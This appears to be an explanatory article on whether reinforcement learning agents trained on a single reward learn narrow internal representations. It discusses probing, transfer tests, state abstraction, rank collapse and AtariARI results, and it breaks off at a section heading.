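# Narrow representations in agents trained on a single reward

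## What is a learned representation, and when is it narrow?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent contains a neural network, which often works from raw input such as the pixels of a screen, without labels showing which things on the screen matter. During training, the network's inner layers learn to turn each screen into a much shorter list of numbers, and the agent chooses its actions using only that list. The list is the agent's *representation* of the screen, and each number in it is a *feature*.

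Researchers often say that an agent trained on a single reward learns a *narrow* representation, one that encodes what the reward depended on and little else. If they are right, the learned features will transfer poorly to a second task, and the agent may not represent facts that never affected the reward. Whether they are right depends partly on what "narrow" means, since people use the word for at least three different conditions of a network.

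### Learning from one reward

Our example is Pong, an Atari table-tennis game whose screen shows two paddles, a ball and two scores. At every time step, the agent receives an *observation* (the screen), chooses an *action* (such as moving its paddle up or down), and gets back a new screen and a *reward*. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) used the change in the game score as the reward. In Pong, this is +1 when the agent wins a point, −1 when it loses one, and 0 on nearly all other steps.

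The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, written π. Training aims to raise the *return*, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less. Echchahed and Castro, in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), write the return from time t as

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the return. A *value function* estimates the return before it arrives. V(s) is the return to expect from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. When the ball is heading for a spot above the agent's paddle, Q for "up" should be higher than Q for "down".

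DQN, short for deep Q-network, learns to estimate Q. The version that Mnih and colleagues built shrinks each colour frame to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the last four images, because a single frame cannot show which way the ball is moving. The *encoder* turns the resulting 28,224 numbers into 256 features. It has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick out local patterns, followed by one fully connected layer. A final linear layer, the *head*, turns the features into an estimate of Q for each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one to keep exploring.

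Training compares the score of the action just taken with a target that the algorithm computes one step later:

target = r + γ · (highest Q in the next state)

The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between target and score. It works backwards through the head and into the encoder, so the same error trains both, which engineers call training "end to end". The algorithm uses no labels for the ball or the opponent's paddle. What the agent sees also affects the weights, because the training examples are drawn at random from its own recent play.

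PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, trains the policy directly. It has a policy head that outputs a probability for each action and a value function that outputs V. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), the agent plays for a stretch and then computes an *advantage* for each action it took, an estimate of how much better things turned out than V had predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. To keep each update small, the algorithm computes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and gives no credit for further improvement once the ratio has moved more than, say, 20 per cent in the intended direction. V helps train the policy by providing the prediction against which the advantage is measured.

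The policy and the value function can have separate networks, as in the simulated robot tasks of Schulman and colleagues. With image input they usually share one encoder, according to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and the training loss then adds the value error to the policy objective. Both terms adjust the encoder, and their adjustments may differ in size and direction.

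What an agent has to learn to maximise a reward differs slightly between algorithms. DQN has to estimate the return of every action accurately, while a PPO policy only has to favour the better action. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained both on the same maze with the same reward, using networks that were identical except for their heads. DQN learned similar features for places in equivalent positions relative to the goal, and PPO learned similar features for places that share a best action.

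### The claim that training discards

Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019) made this claim early and without qualification in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*: "The optimisation procedure naturally discards information that is irrelevant to the task". They add that the resulting features are therefore often unsuitable for new tasks. Both statements appear in the introduction, where they motivate a different method in which the agent learns its features before it receives any reward.

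Six years earlier Mnih and colleagues had mentioned the same tendency as an advantage. Earlier systems had first compressed the image without regard to the game and only then learned to act. Mnih and colleagues suggested that a network trained from pixels to scores might learn features "directly relevant to discriminating action-values". Echchahed and Castro also think a representation should leave some information out. A self-driving car, in their example, needs to represent the positions of other vehicles and the state of the traffic lights, but not the colour of the buildings. They argue that excess information slows learning, but that leaving out too much prevents the agent from learning the best policy. A narrow representation becomes a problem only when the reward changes or when an omitted detail, such as the colour of a building, turns out to matter.

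It is not obvious that training discards any information, and finding out whether it does requires measurements. Neither the DQN loss nor the PPO loss penalizes surplus information. An encoder's initial random weights already pass on much of the image, and training changes them to reduce the error, so information that has no bearing on the error might survive. However, the encoder has only 256 features to represent 28,224 inputs, and if training greatly amplifies the ball and the paddle, they may drown out everything else.

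### Three things "narrow" can mean

A well-trained Pong agent might play exactly the same way whatever the opponent's score on the screen is. At least three different conditions inside the network would produce this behaviour.

The fact may be *absent* from the representation. The encoder then produces the same 256 numbers for two screens that differ only in the opponent's score, and nothing downstream of the encoder can recover the difference.

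Or the fact may be *present but hard to read*. The score affects the features, but it is so mixed up with the positions of the ball and paddles that no weighted sum of the features recovers it, although a further network with several layers could. This matters because heads tend to be simple. Sathish (2025) observed in *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* that the features of standard deep reinforcement learning models can be highly correlated, which limits what a linear model can do with them on a new task.

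The last possibility is that the fact is *present and readable but unused*. A weighted sum of the features gives the opponent's score, but the head gives that sum no weight, so changing it inside the network would not change the chosen action.

Strictly speaking, a representation is narrow when a fact is absent from it or hard to read out. If the fact is there and readable but goes unused, the problem is in the policy. Someone watching the agent play can't tell these three cases apart, but their remedies differ a great deal. An unused fact needs only a new head of the same kind, a fact that is hard to read out needs a more powerful head, and an absent fact requires retraining the encoder.

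### Probing

One of the two main ways to find out what a representation holds is to try to read known facts from it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the standard tool for this, a small linear model that learns to predict something from a network's internal activations.

Atari games suit this method because the console keeps the true state of the game in 128 bytes of memory. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, used annotated program code for 22 games to work out which bytes hold which facts. For Pong they found six: the position of the agent's paddle, two coordinates for the ball, the position of the other paddle and the two scores. They then froze an encoder, ran it on 35,000 frames, trained a linear classifier to predict each byte from the encoder's 256 features,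 and tested it on separate frames. Because the encoder was frozen, the classifier could use only information already in those features. They built the benchmark for encoders trained without reward, but the procedure works for any encoder.

Suppose the probe for the opponent's score does badly. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, notes that researchers take a low result to mean that the fact is missing or not usable. A linear probe can't distinguish a missing fact from one that is hard to read out, and it can't show whether the agent uses the fact. A bigger, nonlinear probe might find a fact that a linear one misses, but it might also memorise its training examples. Belinkov therefore recommends checks such as one by Hewitt and Liang, who trained the probe on randomised labels to measure how much it could memorise.

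High probe scores can also mislead. In Pong, a good player's paddle follows the ball, so a probe could predict the ball's height from features that encode only the paddle. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this kind of error. Its probes beat chance on a fact whose own feature was missing from the representation, and they did better as the fact's correlation with some other feature rose. The agent's habits can also inflate a probe's accuracy. If the agent keeps the game in a handful of situations, a probe that always guesses the most common answer will look accurate. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) therefore reports the share of the possible improvement over that guess, (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority). If the most common answer is right 80 per cent of the time, an accuracy of 90 per cent scores only 0.5 on this scale. The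 same work also runs its probes on random play, where the agent's habits have no influence.

Only an intervention on the network can show that the policy doesn't use a fact. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes should be used only to generate hypotheses, which interventions then confirm or refute. *When Does Reward Teach State?* follows this approach. It uses a probe to find the direction in the features that carries a fact, then pushes the activations along that direction and checks whether the agent's preferred action changes as it should. It compares the result with that of an equally large push in a random direction. If the probe succeeds but the push has no more effect than the random one, the fact is readable from the features, but the policy probably doesn't use it.

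### Reuse on another task

The other approach is to test the features on a new task. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022) used a strict form of this test, called *frozen transfer*, in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a DQN agent to reach one goal in a small maze, copied its encoder into a new agent, froze it, and trained only a new head to reach a different goal. They compared this agent with one that learned the second task from scratch and could change all its weights. If the agent with the frozen encoder learns more slowly, the result is *negative transfer*.

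Frozen transfer detects absence and poor readability, but only for facts that the new task needs, and it does not by itself distinguish between the two. Varying the head helps. In the maze used by Wang and colleagues, there was no transfer with linear heads, but some encoders did transfer to nonlinear ones. Frozen transfer cannot detect non-use, because the experimenter discards the old head, which is where the fact went unused. If the second reward depends on a readable fact that the first policy ignored, a new head can learn quickly from the old features, and the test records a success because those features already contained the fact.

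*Fine-tuning* continues training on the new task with every weight free to change. It is more forgiving, but it gives weaker evidence about the features. After a good result, the encoder may simply have learned during the second task what it lacked after the first. A bad result can have causes other than missing information. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent that has to fine-tune to beat learning from scratch may not have learned a representation at all.

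### Why an untrained network belongs in the comparison

A probe score or transfer result means little on its own, because even a network with random weights carries information about its input. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) examined a network that assembles molecules step by step and had been trained on a single reward, a standard estimate of how drug-like the finished molecule is. Linear probes read chemical properties from its 256 features very well, but they did essentially as well on every property with a randomly initialised copy of the network. On drug-likeness itself, the two scores were within 0.005 of each other. The high scores therefore don't show that the reward taught the network chemistry, since the information came from the network's design and the description of the atoms in its input.

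Researchers can also wrongly blame the reward for a missing feature. If a probe cannot find the opponent's score in a trained Pong agent, the reason may be that this kind of encoder never passes on such a small detail. Anand and colleagues therefore probed an untrained encoder as a floor and trained another on the labels themselves as a ceiling, to see how much the design could carry.

This baseline makes the claim of Grimm and colleagues testable. If training discards a fact, the fact should be harder to read after training than it was from random weights. If the two scores are equal, training has neither removed the fact nor made it easier to read, which is a weaker kind of narrowness and needs a different explanation. Without the baseline, a low score from the trained agent is consistent with either case.

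The same control, an encoder with random weights, also improves tests of whether features can be reused on a new task. A frozen trained encoder is at a disadvantage against a network that learns from scratch, because only the network can adapt its features to the new task. A frozen random encoder can't adapt its features either, so comparing the two frozen encoders comes closer to isolating how training on the first reward changed the features.

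## What information does one reward require an agent to keep?

An agent can earn the most reward without telling every state of its world apart. If two states offer the same rewards for the same actions, now and later, the agent can treat them as one state without losing any reward. A rule for merging states is called a *state abstraction*. For a given reward, the theory of state abstraction identifies which facts an agent could ignore and still act optimally, but not whether a trained network has ignored them.

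### Merging states in a small room

For example, an agent might move around a room divided into a 3 by 3 grid of squares, with a goal in the top right corner. The room also contains a lamp that is on or off and a vase that is whole or broken, which makes 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 states. It can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. The lamp and the vase affect neither the reward nor the agent's movement.

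Researchers describe such a problem as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a discount factor, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that this action leads to state s′. The most demanding of the usual rules for merging states is *bisimulation*. As Halvagal and colleagues write it, two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a and every class C of bisimilar states,

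r(s, a) = r(t, a)

Σ P(s, a, s′) = Σ P(t, a, s′), where both sums run over the states s′ in C.

For two states to be grouped together, every action must earn the same reward in both and have the same chance of leading into each group. Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* gives an algorithm that starts with a rough grouping and splits it until it reaches the coarsest one that meets these conditions.

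In the room, we start by putting the goal in its own class and grouping the other squares by what each action earns. Moving right earns 1 only in the square to the left of the goal, and moving up earns 1 only in the square below it, so each of these two squares forms its own class. The other six squares earn nothing immediately, so they start in one class. We then split them by where their actions lead. The top left corner, the centre and the bottom right corner lead to the squares next to the goal by different moves, so each gets its own class. One more split separates the last three squares. The lamp and the vase never divide a class, so we end with 9 classes of 4 states, one for each square. The result would be the same if the agent could break the vase by bumping into it.

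A less strict rule merges states whose actions have equal optimal values, Q\*(s, a) = Q\*(t, a) for every a. Here Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving right from the square to the left of the goal is worth 1. Moving up wastes a step against the wall and is worth 0.9, while moving left or down is worth 0.81. The square below the goal has the same values, except that up is worth 1 and right is worth 0.9, so the rule keeps the two squares separate. Checking the other squares shows that all nine differ, so this rule also gives 9 classes.

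The agent needs fewer classes if merged states only have to share an optimal action. Moving up is optimal from any square below the top row, and moving right is optimal from the two top-row squares left of the goal. An agent that moves up until it reaches the wall, then right, needs only 2 classes besides the goal. If the optimal action must also have the same value in all merged states, squares at different distances from the goal need separate classes again, which makes 6 besides the goal.

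Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, ordered these rules from fine to coarse. They also included a rule that requires equal action values under every policy, which they placed just after bisimulation. A coarser rule allows every merger that a finer one allows, and may allow more.

| What merged states must share | Classes in the room, counting the goal |
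|---|---|
| Everything (no merging) | 36 |
| Rewards and transitions between classes (bisimulation) | 9 |
| Optimal value of every action | 9 |
| An optimal action and its value | 7 |
| An optimal action | 3 |

### Why a learner may need more than its finished policy does

The coarsest rule, which merges states that share an optimal action, keeps enough information to act well but not always enough to learn or plan. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman review what happens when an algorithm is given only the merged states. Under every rule except the coarsest, an optimal plan for the merged problem is also optimal in the original one. Q-learning, the method on which DQN is based, behaves well when states are merged by bisimulation or equal action values, but under the coarsest rule it can settle on a policy that is suboptimal in the original problem. For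 example, "up" may be the best move in two states but earn far more in one of them. Once the states are merged, the algorithm can record only one blended value for "up", so it may misjudge actions that lead to either state.

Their example is a grid in which the state includes a colour and a counter as well as the agent's coordinates X and Y. One action changes the colour and carries a larger penalty the higher the current colour number is. An agent can always choose well without knowing the colour, but it needs the colour to estimate the value of every action, because the colour determines the penalty for that bad action. Preserving the value of every action therefore requires colour, X and Y, while preserving the best action and its value requires only X and Y. Preserving the best action alone requires just X, but standard planning with X alone produces a suboptimal policy.

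When comparing DQN and PPO, "irrelevant to the task" is ambiguous unless we specify what the network has to compute. A fact that is irrelevant to good behaviour can still affect what DQN has to learn, because DQN is also trained to predict the value of any bad actions the agent tries.

### Mirror images

The room has a symmetry that none of these rules uses. Reflecting the room across the diagonal through the goal swaps the square to the left of the goal with the square below it. The two squares are the same problem with the moves relabelled, since "right" in one does what "up" does in the other.

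Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a framework for such cases based on *MDP homomorphisms*, which map one MDP onto another while preserving its structure and may relabel the actions. For a symmetry g, which sends each state s to g·s and each action a to g·a, the conditions are

P(s, a, s′) = P(g·s, g·a, g·s′) and r(s, a) = r(g·s, g·a).

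In the room, g swaps the two coordinates, "up" with "right", and "down" with "left". The three squares on the diagonal map to themselves, and the other six form three pairs. Merging each pair leaves six classes.

An ordinary DQN head could not work from those 6 classes alone, because each of its outputs is tied to a fixed action. If the encoder gave identical features to two mirror-image squares on either side of the diagonal, the head could not assign the value 1 to "right" in one and to "up" in the other. The network can represent mirror images similarly, but it has to preserve some difference between them.

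In most environments, situations match less neatly than in this room. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that exact rules can't merge any situations when no two are exactly alike. In Pong, moving the ball by one pixel may slightly change the future. Approximate rules therefore allow small differences between merged situations. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an approximate bisimulation by two numbers, the largest difference in reward between merged states and the largest difference in their chances of reaching each class of merged states. Which details count as irrelevant under such a rule depends on how much error we accept.

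### What training may drop and what it will drop

These results give the minimum information an encoder must keep. A head cannot give different outputs for states with identical features, so a DQN encoder with accurate values must separate all nine squares. A PPO encoder that supports both an optimal policy and an accurate value function must separate seven classes, and one that supports only the policy needs to separate only three. But neither loss penalizes extra information, so an encoder that separates all 36 states can reach the same loss as one that separates only the nine squares, provided the head's output does not depend on the lamp or the vase.

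The theory thus shows that training may drop the lamp, but whether it does depends on the network, its starting weights and the path that learning takes. A model with two weights shows how the starting weights can matter. Suppose the encoder multiplies a lamp signal, +1 for on and −1 for off, by a weight u, and the head multiplies the result by a weight w. The lamp then shifts the value estimate up or down by w·u, when it should have no effect. Training in very small steps drives the product w·u to zero and leaves the difference u² − w² unchanged. If u starts at 1 and w at 0.5, training ends with w = 0 and u = √0.75, or about 0.87. The lamp then no longer affects the value estimate, but the encoder still carries it at 87 per cent of its original strength. If the starting values are swapped, u falls to zero and the lamp disappears from the representation.

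In both runs the error goes to zero and the behaviour is identical. Once the lamp no longer affects the output, training on the reward no longer changes u, though other things may. Many engineers add *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, and nothing in the reward would then counteract the shrinking of u. In a real network the same weights also encode the agent's position, so updates that improve the position features can disturb the lamp signal.

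*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports experiments on image classifiers, which were trained on labels rather than rewards. The networks learned to classify one feature of an image while other features varied independently of the label. The target feature was easier to decode from the trained networks' layers than from an untrained network's. The irrelevant features were harder to decode, but decoding still beat chance. If reward training works in the same way, a probe should often still be able to decode the lamp, though less accurately than from an untrained agent. An agent differs from a classifier, however, because its targets keep changing as it learns and its own behaviour determines which examples it sees.

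The encoder's width would not force it to discard the lamp, because 256 features are far more than it needs to represent 36 states. Even with Atari screens, where features are scarcer, the width alone doesn't determine whether the encoder discards the opponent's score or the background texture.

The way an agent learns values can add structure that the immediate reward lacks. DQN's target includes the estimated value of the next state, so its features depend partly on which states follow which. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a network trained on a very large number of value predictions at once learns features that align with the main patterns in how states lead to one another. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) contrasts that result with learning without the extra predictions, and concludes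 that adding them brings useful information about the environment into the representation. An agent with one reward therefore can't rely on value learning to add this structure to the same extent.

### The fall in effective rank

A network can also lose capacity that its task does need. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this loss through the *effective rank* of the features. They collected the features of many sampled states in a matrix Φ, with one column for each of d features, and computed its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d. These measure how strongly the features extend along d perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the number of directions needed to cover 99 per cent of the total:

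effective rank = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

If four features have singular values of 90, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two make up 99.5 per cent of the total, and the effective rank is 2.

Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on fixed sets of recorded Atari play, which is called *offline* reinforcement learning. The effective rank fell after an initial period, and eventually only 20 to 100 of 512 directions were active. It still fell when they used four times as much data. In agents that collected their own data, the rank fell sooner when the agents made more updates per step of play. Scores generally fell along with the rank.

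They traced the fall in rank to *bootstrapping*, the use of a network's own earlier estimates as training targets. The rank fell even when they reset the network's weights for each new set of targets, and even when they held the policy fixed. When they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns actually observed, the rank no longer fell. In a small gridworld, a network trained directly on the correct optimal values kept a much higher rank.

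In a simplified mathematical model, many rounds of bootstrapping can make a few directions dominate the estimate, even though all directions start equal. Each round of training multiplies the previous estimate by the same matrix, which shrinks some directions more than others, and then adds the reward again. If a direction shrinks to 0.9 of its size each round, its contributions add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which approaches 10. If it shrinks to 0.1, the sum approaches only about 1.11.

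To test whether the fall causes poor play, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty on the gap between the squares of the largest and smallest singular values. In offline training, DQN improved on all 16 Atari games, with a median gain of 74.5 per cent, and CQL, an offline algorithm, improved on 11, with a median gain of 14.1 per cent. Among agents that collected their own data, the median score rose by 20.6 per cent for Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, but fell by 11.5 per cent for DQN itself.

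In a larger offline study, *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) reproduced the correlation between rank and performance on Atari with a narrow range of training settings, but it disappeared when they widened the range. Some networks with a collapsed rank scored as well as the best ones, and some with a high rank played badly. The activation function, which each unit applies to its input, had a large effect. Switching from ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs, to tanh raised the final rank by about 67. Rank and score were strongly correlated in ReLU networks and uncorrelated in tanh networks. Gulcehre and colleagues also concluded that bootstrapping alone could not explain the collapse in rank.

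Gulcehre and colleagues describe up to three phases in the training of an offline DQN agent. Within a handful of updates, the rank drops sharply, sometimes to a single digit, as the network learns simple behaviour that ignores most of the variation in its input. The rank then rises as the agent learns more complex, higher-reward behaviour. In some runs it later collapses again as many ReLU units stop responding to any input, and the score often collapses too. The early drop does no harm, and in some runs scores improved as the rank fell. They speculate that the network was learning to rely less on spurious parts of the screen, which is close to the discarding that Grimm and colleagues described. Because the rank rises in the next phase, a network may become narrower early in training and broader later.

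Later work on simulated robots showed that an agent can keep learning even when its network's rank is low. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained very wide value networks under deliberately harsh conditions, with up to 16 updates for each step in the environment. In HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged model learns to run, more than three quarters of the units became dormant (almost inactive) and the rank collapsed, yet the agent's return kept rising. In most of their runs across five tasks, the rank was highest before training and fell once the network began learning to predict value, even where the agent went on to learn successfully.

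The reward does not fix the final rank either. In *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train walking policies for three robots and measured feature rank with a related formula. Networks with normalisation and shortcut connections between layers kept about 17 to 24 more effective dimensions than plain networks, although the two designs can earn comparable returns. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that deeper plain networks had lower ranks, more dormant units and lower returns. In the Atari experiments of *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026), an extra loss that spreads features evenly in all directions raised both rank and reward. It also reduced the number of dormant units, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain, so the higher reward may not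 have come from rank alone.

A representation's rank is also a poor guide to which facts it contains. In the room, an encoder with nine features, each active in a single square, could have rank 9 but contain no information about the lamp. Another encoder, whose features are a constant, the two coordinates, the lamp and the vase, would have a rank of only 5, but a linear probe could read the lamp from it perfectly. A fact could even lie outside the effective rank, in the last 1 per cent of the singular values, where it would be faint but still readable.

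A collapse in rank can also remove information that the reward requires. In Kumar and colleagues' gridworld, the features fit the correct optimal values steadily worse as the rank fell, so the network was losing distinctions that its reward required. A fall in rank makes it more likely that the network no longer represents the lamp, but only a probe for the lamp can confirm this.

### DQN and PPO in the same labyrinth

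We can compare these groupings with trained networks using the maze experiment by Halvagal and colleagues, in which DQN and PPO arranged their features differently under the same reward. The maze came from a study of mice and takes six two-way choices to solve. The agents saw it from above as an image, had 200 steps to reach the goal, and earned a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere.

The labyrinth branches like a tree, so many places are equivalent under an MDP homomorphism. For example, two side branches at the same distance from the correct route can pose the same problem with different compass directions. The maze is small enough to list every state, so the researchers could work out these equivalences exactly. A table-based learner solved the maze faster with equivalent places merged than it solved the full version.

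The two agents had identical encoders, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers of 128 units each, and trained until they consistently solved the maze. The researchers recorded the features for every state, subtracted the average feature vector, and computed the *cosine similarity* between the features of each pair of states. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The researchers compared the average similarity for pairs equivalent under the homomorphism, pairs with the same optimal action, and all pairs.

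By this measure, DQN grouped equivalent places but not places with the same optimal action, and PPO did the opposite. Halvagal and colleagues infer that the training signal from PPO's policy outweighed the signal from its value function, which shared the encoder and might have been expected to make its features more like DQN's. PPO's value estimates were less accurate than DQN's.

The result would mean little if the two groupings were nearly the same, so the researchers measured how much they overlapped. Of all pairs of states, 2.4 per cent were equivalent under the homomorphism and 30 per cent shared an optimal action. Of the equivalent pairs, 62 per cent also shared an optimal action, which explains why the DQN features were slightly similar for states with the same optimal action. Only 5 per cent of the pairs that shared an optimal action were equivalent, too few for equivalence to account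 for PPO's grouping by action.

The DQN network could not have merged equivalent places completely, because the optimal actions differ in 38 per cent of the equivalent pairs, and the head could not choose correctly in both places from identical features. Features with high cosine similarity can still have small differences that carry essential information. A probe might therefore still detect distinctions in either network that seem absent when judged by similarity scores alone.

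DQN also reuses past play, while PPO learns only from fresh play. To separate the effect of this difference from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues added a third algorithm, Deep SARSA(n), which learns action values as DQN does but from fresh play as PPO does. They trained all three algorithms on a smaller maze with four choices, random starting places and extra rewards for progress towards the goal. Deep SARSA(n) grouped equivalent places, as DQN did. The learning objective is therefore more likely than the data to explain the difference between DQN and PPO, at least in this maze.

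During training, both networks first represented almost all states more similarly, then kept only the similarities typical of their algorithm. This pattern appeared before performance peaked. The evidence is weaker outside the maze. In Pong and in CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the researchers had no exact list of equivalent states, so they used mirror images instead. Only DQN gave mirrored states more similar features than random pairs, and the effect was slight in Pong.

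This is indirect evidence that training discards information, because the labyrinth contains nothing like the lamp, whose state varies independently and never affects the reward. The experiment does show that the reward alone does not determine how a network arranges its features. In terms of the room example, DQN's features lean towards the 6 classes that merge mirror images, and PPO's lean towards the 3 that group states by action.

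### Transfer between three Atari games

Halvagal and colleagues expected DQN's arrangement to be more useful for a new task, because symmetries of the environment can carry over from one game to another while the right actions usually change. They trained agents on Breakout, Space Invaders or Pong for 10 million steps, then replaced the head and fine-tuned the whole network on one of the other two games. The table gives average scores at the end of training on the new game, for agents that started from scratch and agents that had first learned another game. Each average comes from three runs with different random seeds.

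| New game | Earlier game | DQN, from scratch → after earlier game | PPO, from scratch → after earlier game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
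| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

DQN reached a higher final score after training on an earlier game in five of the six combinations, and PPO did in one. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, DQN's score in Space Invaders rose from 19.27 to 20.17, but both scores have standard deviations above 2. QR-DQN, a variant that learns the whole distribution of returns, also benefited less clearly than DQN.

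DQN's one large loss came when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong. Halvagal and colleagues point out that the symmetry changes direction between these games, and that DQN gained most when it moved from Space Invaders to Breakout, where the direction stays the same. The direction also changes from Breakout to Pong, but DQN's score rose slightly in that move. Three games are too few to settle whether symmetry explains the pattern.

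How long agents trained on the first game also mattered. In a test with a single seed, agents that had spent 200 million steps on the first game gained nothing from it or did worse. The researchers suspect plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training, which would hurt transfer regardless of what the features contained.

Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that the link between feature arrangement and transfer is only a correlation. DQN and PPO, which they compared on Atari, differ in many ways, and the SARSA control covered only the maze. A more decisive experiment, which they propose but did not run, would add a loss that makes PPO represent symmetric states similarly and test whether it then transfers better.

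## What do probes find inside agents trained on Atari scores?

The most direct test of whether reward training discards facts is in a short appendix to the 2019 benchmark paper by Anand and colleagues. They applied their benchmark, AtariARI (the Atari Annotated RAM Interface), to agents trained only on the game score. In nearly every game, linear probes recovered less information from the agents' features than from the features of a network with random weights. On average, this supports the claim that training discards facts, but the individual games fit the claim much less well.

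### How AtariARI scores an encoder

AtariARI labels 308 state variables across its 22 games. They include 124 positions of enemies and other larger objects and 27 positions of small objects such as balls and missiles. Others are specific to one game, such as whether each brick in Breakout remains, or which room the player occupies in Montezuma's Revenge.

Each variable fills one byte of the console's memory and can take any whole value from 0 to 255. The probe is therefore a linear classifier with 256 possible answers, and any answer other than the exact value counts as equally wrong. If the ball's height is 120, an answer of 121 is scored the same as an answer of 5.

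Anand and colleagues grade the answers by their *F1 score*, which combines two quantities. For the value 120, *precision* is the share of the probe's "120" answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of frames with a true value of 120 that the probe labels correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If the ball is at height 120 in 100 test frames, and the probe predicts 120 in 50 frames and is correct in 40 of them, its precision for that value is 0.8, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is about 0.53. A variable's score is the average F1 over its values, and a perfect score is 1. F1 is harder to inflate than accuracy. On frames from random play, always guessing the most common value gives an average accuracy of 0.24 but an F1 of 0.14.

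### Trained features score below untrained ones

In Appendix E of their paper, Anand and colleagues fitted the usual probes to the features of PPO agents trained for 50 million frames. The frames for the probes came from a PPO agent's play, with a random action taken a fifth of the time. The mean F1 was 0.27, compared with 0.38 for an untrained encoder of the same design on the same frames and 0.11 for guessing the most common value.

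Two other encoders show that the design can capture far more of this information. One was trained directly on the labels and reached 0.78. The other reached 0.62 using ST-DIM, a *self-supervised* method that needs neither labels nor rewards. It learns to tell pairs of consecutive screens from non-consecutive pairs. The comparison with ST-DIM is somewhat unfair to the PPO agents, because ST-DIM's loss pushes the encoder towards linearly predictable features, the kind a linear probe can read. PPO's loss does not favour that format for the facts on the benchmark's list.

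| Game | Agent's score | Commonest value | Untrained | PPO | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Boxing | 93.3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Private Eye | −10 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
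| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Mean of 22 games | | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The PPO features scored below the untrained ones in 20 of the 22 games, tied with them in Asteroids, and scored higher only in Tennis.

Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and ask for "thorough investigation over different policies and models". The appendix gives one figure per game, with no spread between training runs and no breakdown by variable. The missing breakdown is the more serious gap. If training keeps only information that helps earn reward, probes of a Boxing agent should still recover the two boxers' positions but do worse on less useful facts. A single average for the game cannot show this pattern directly, although a very low average can rule it out.

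### Pong and Boxing: skilled play from unreadable features

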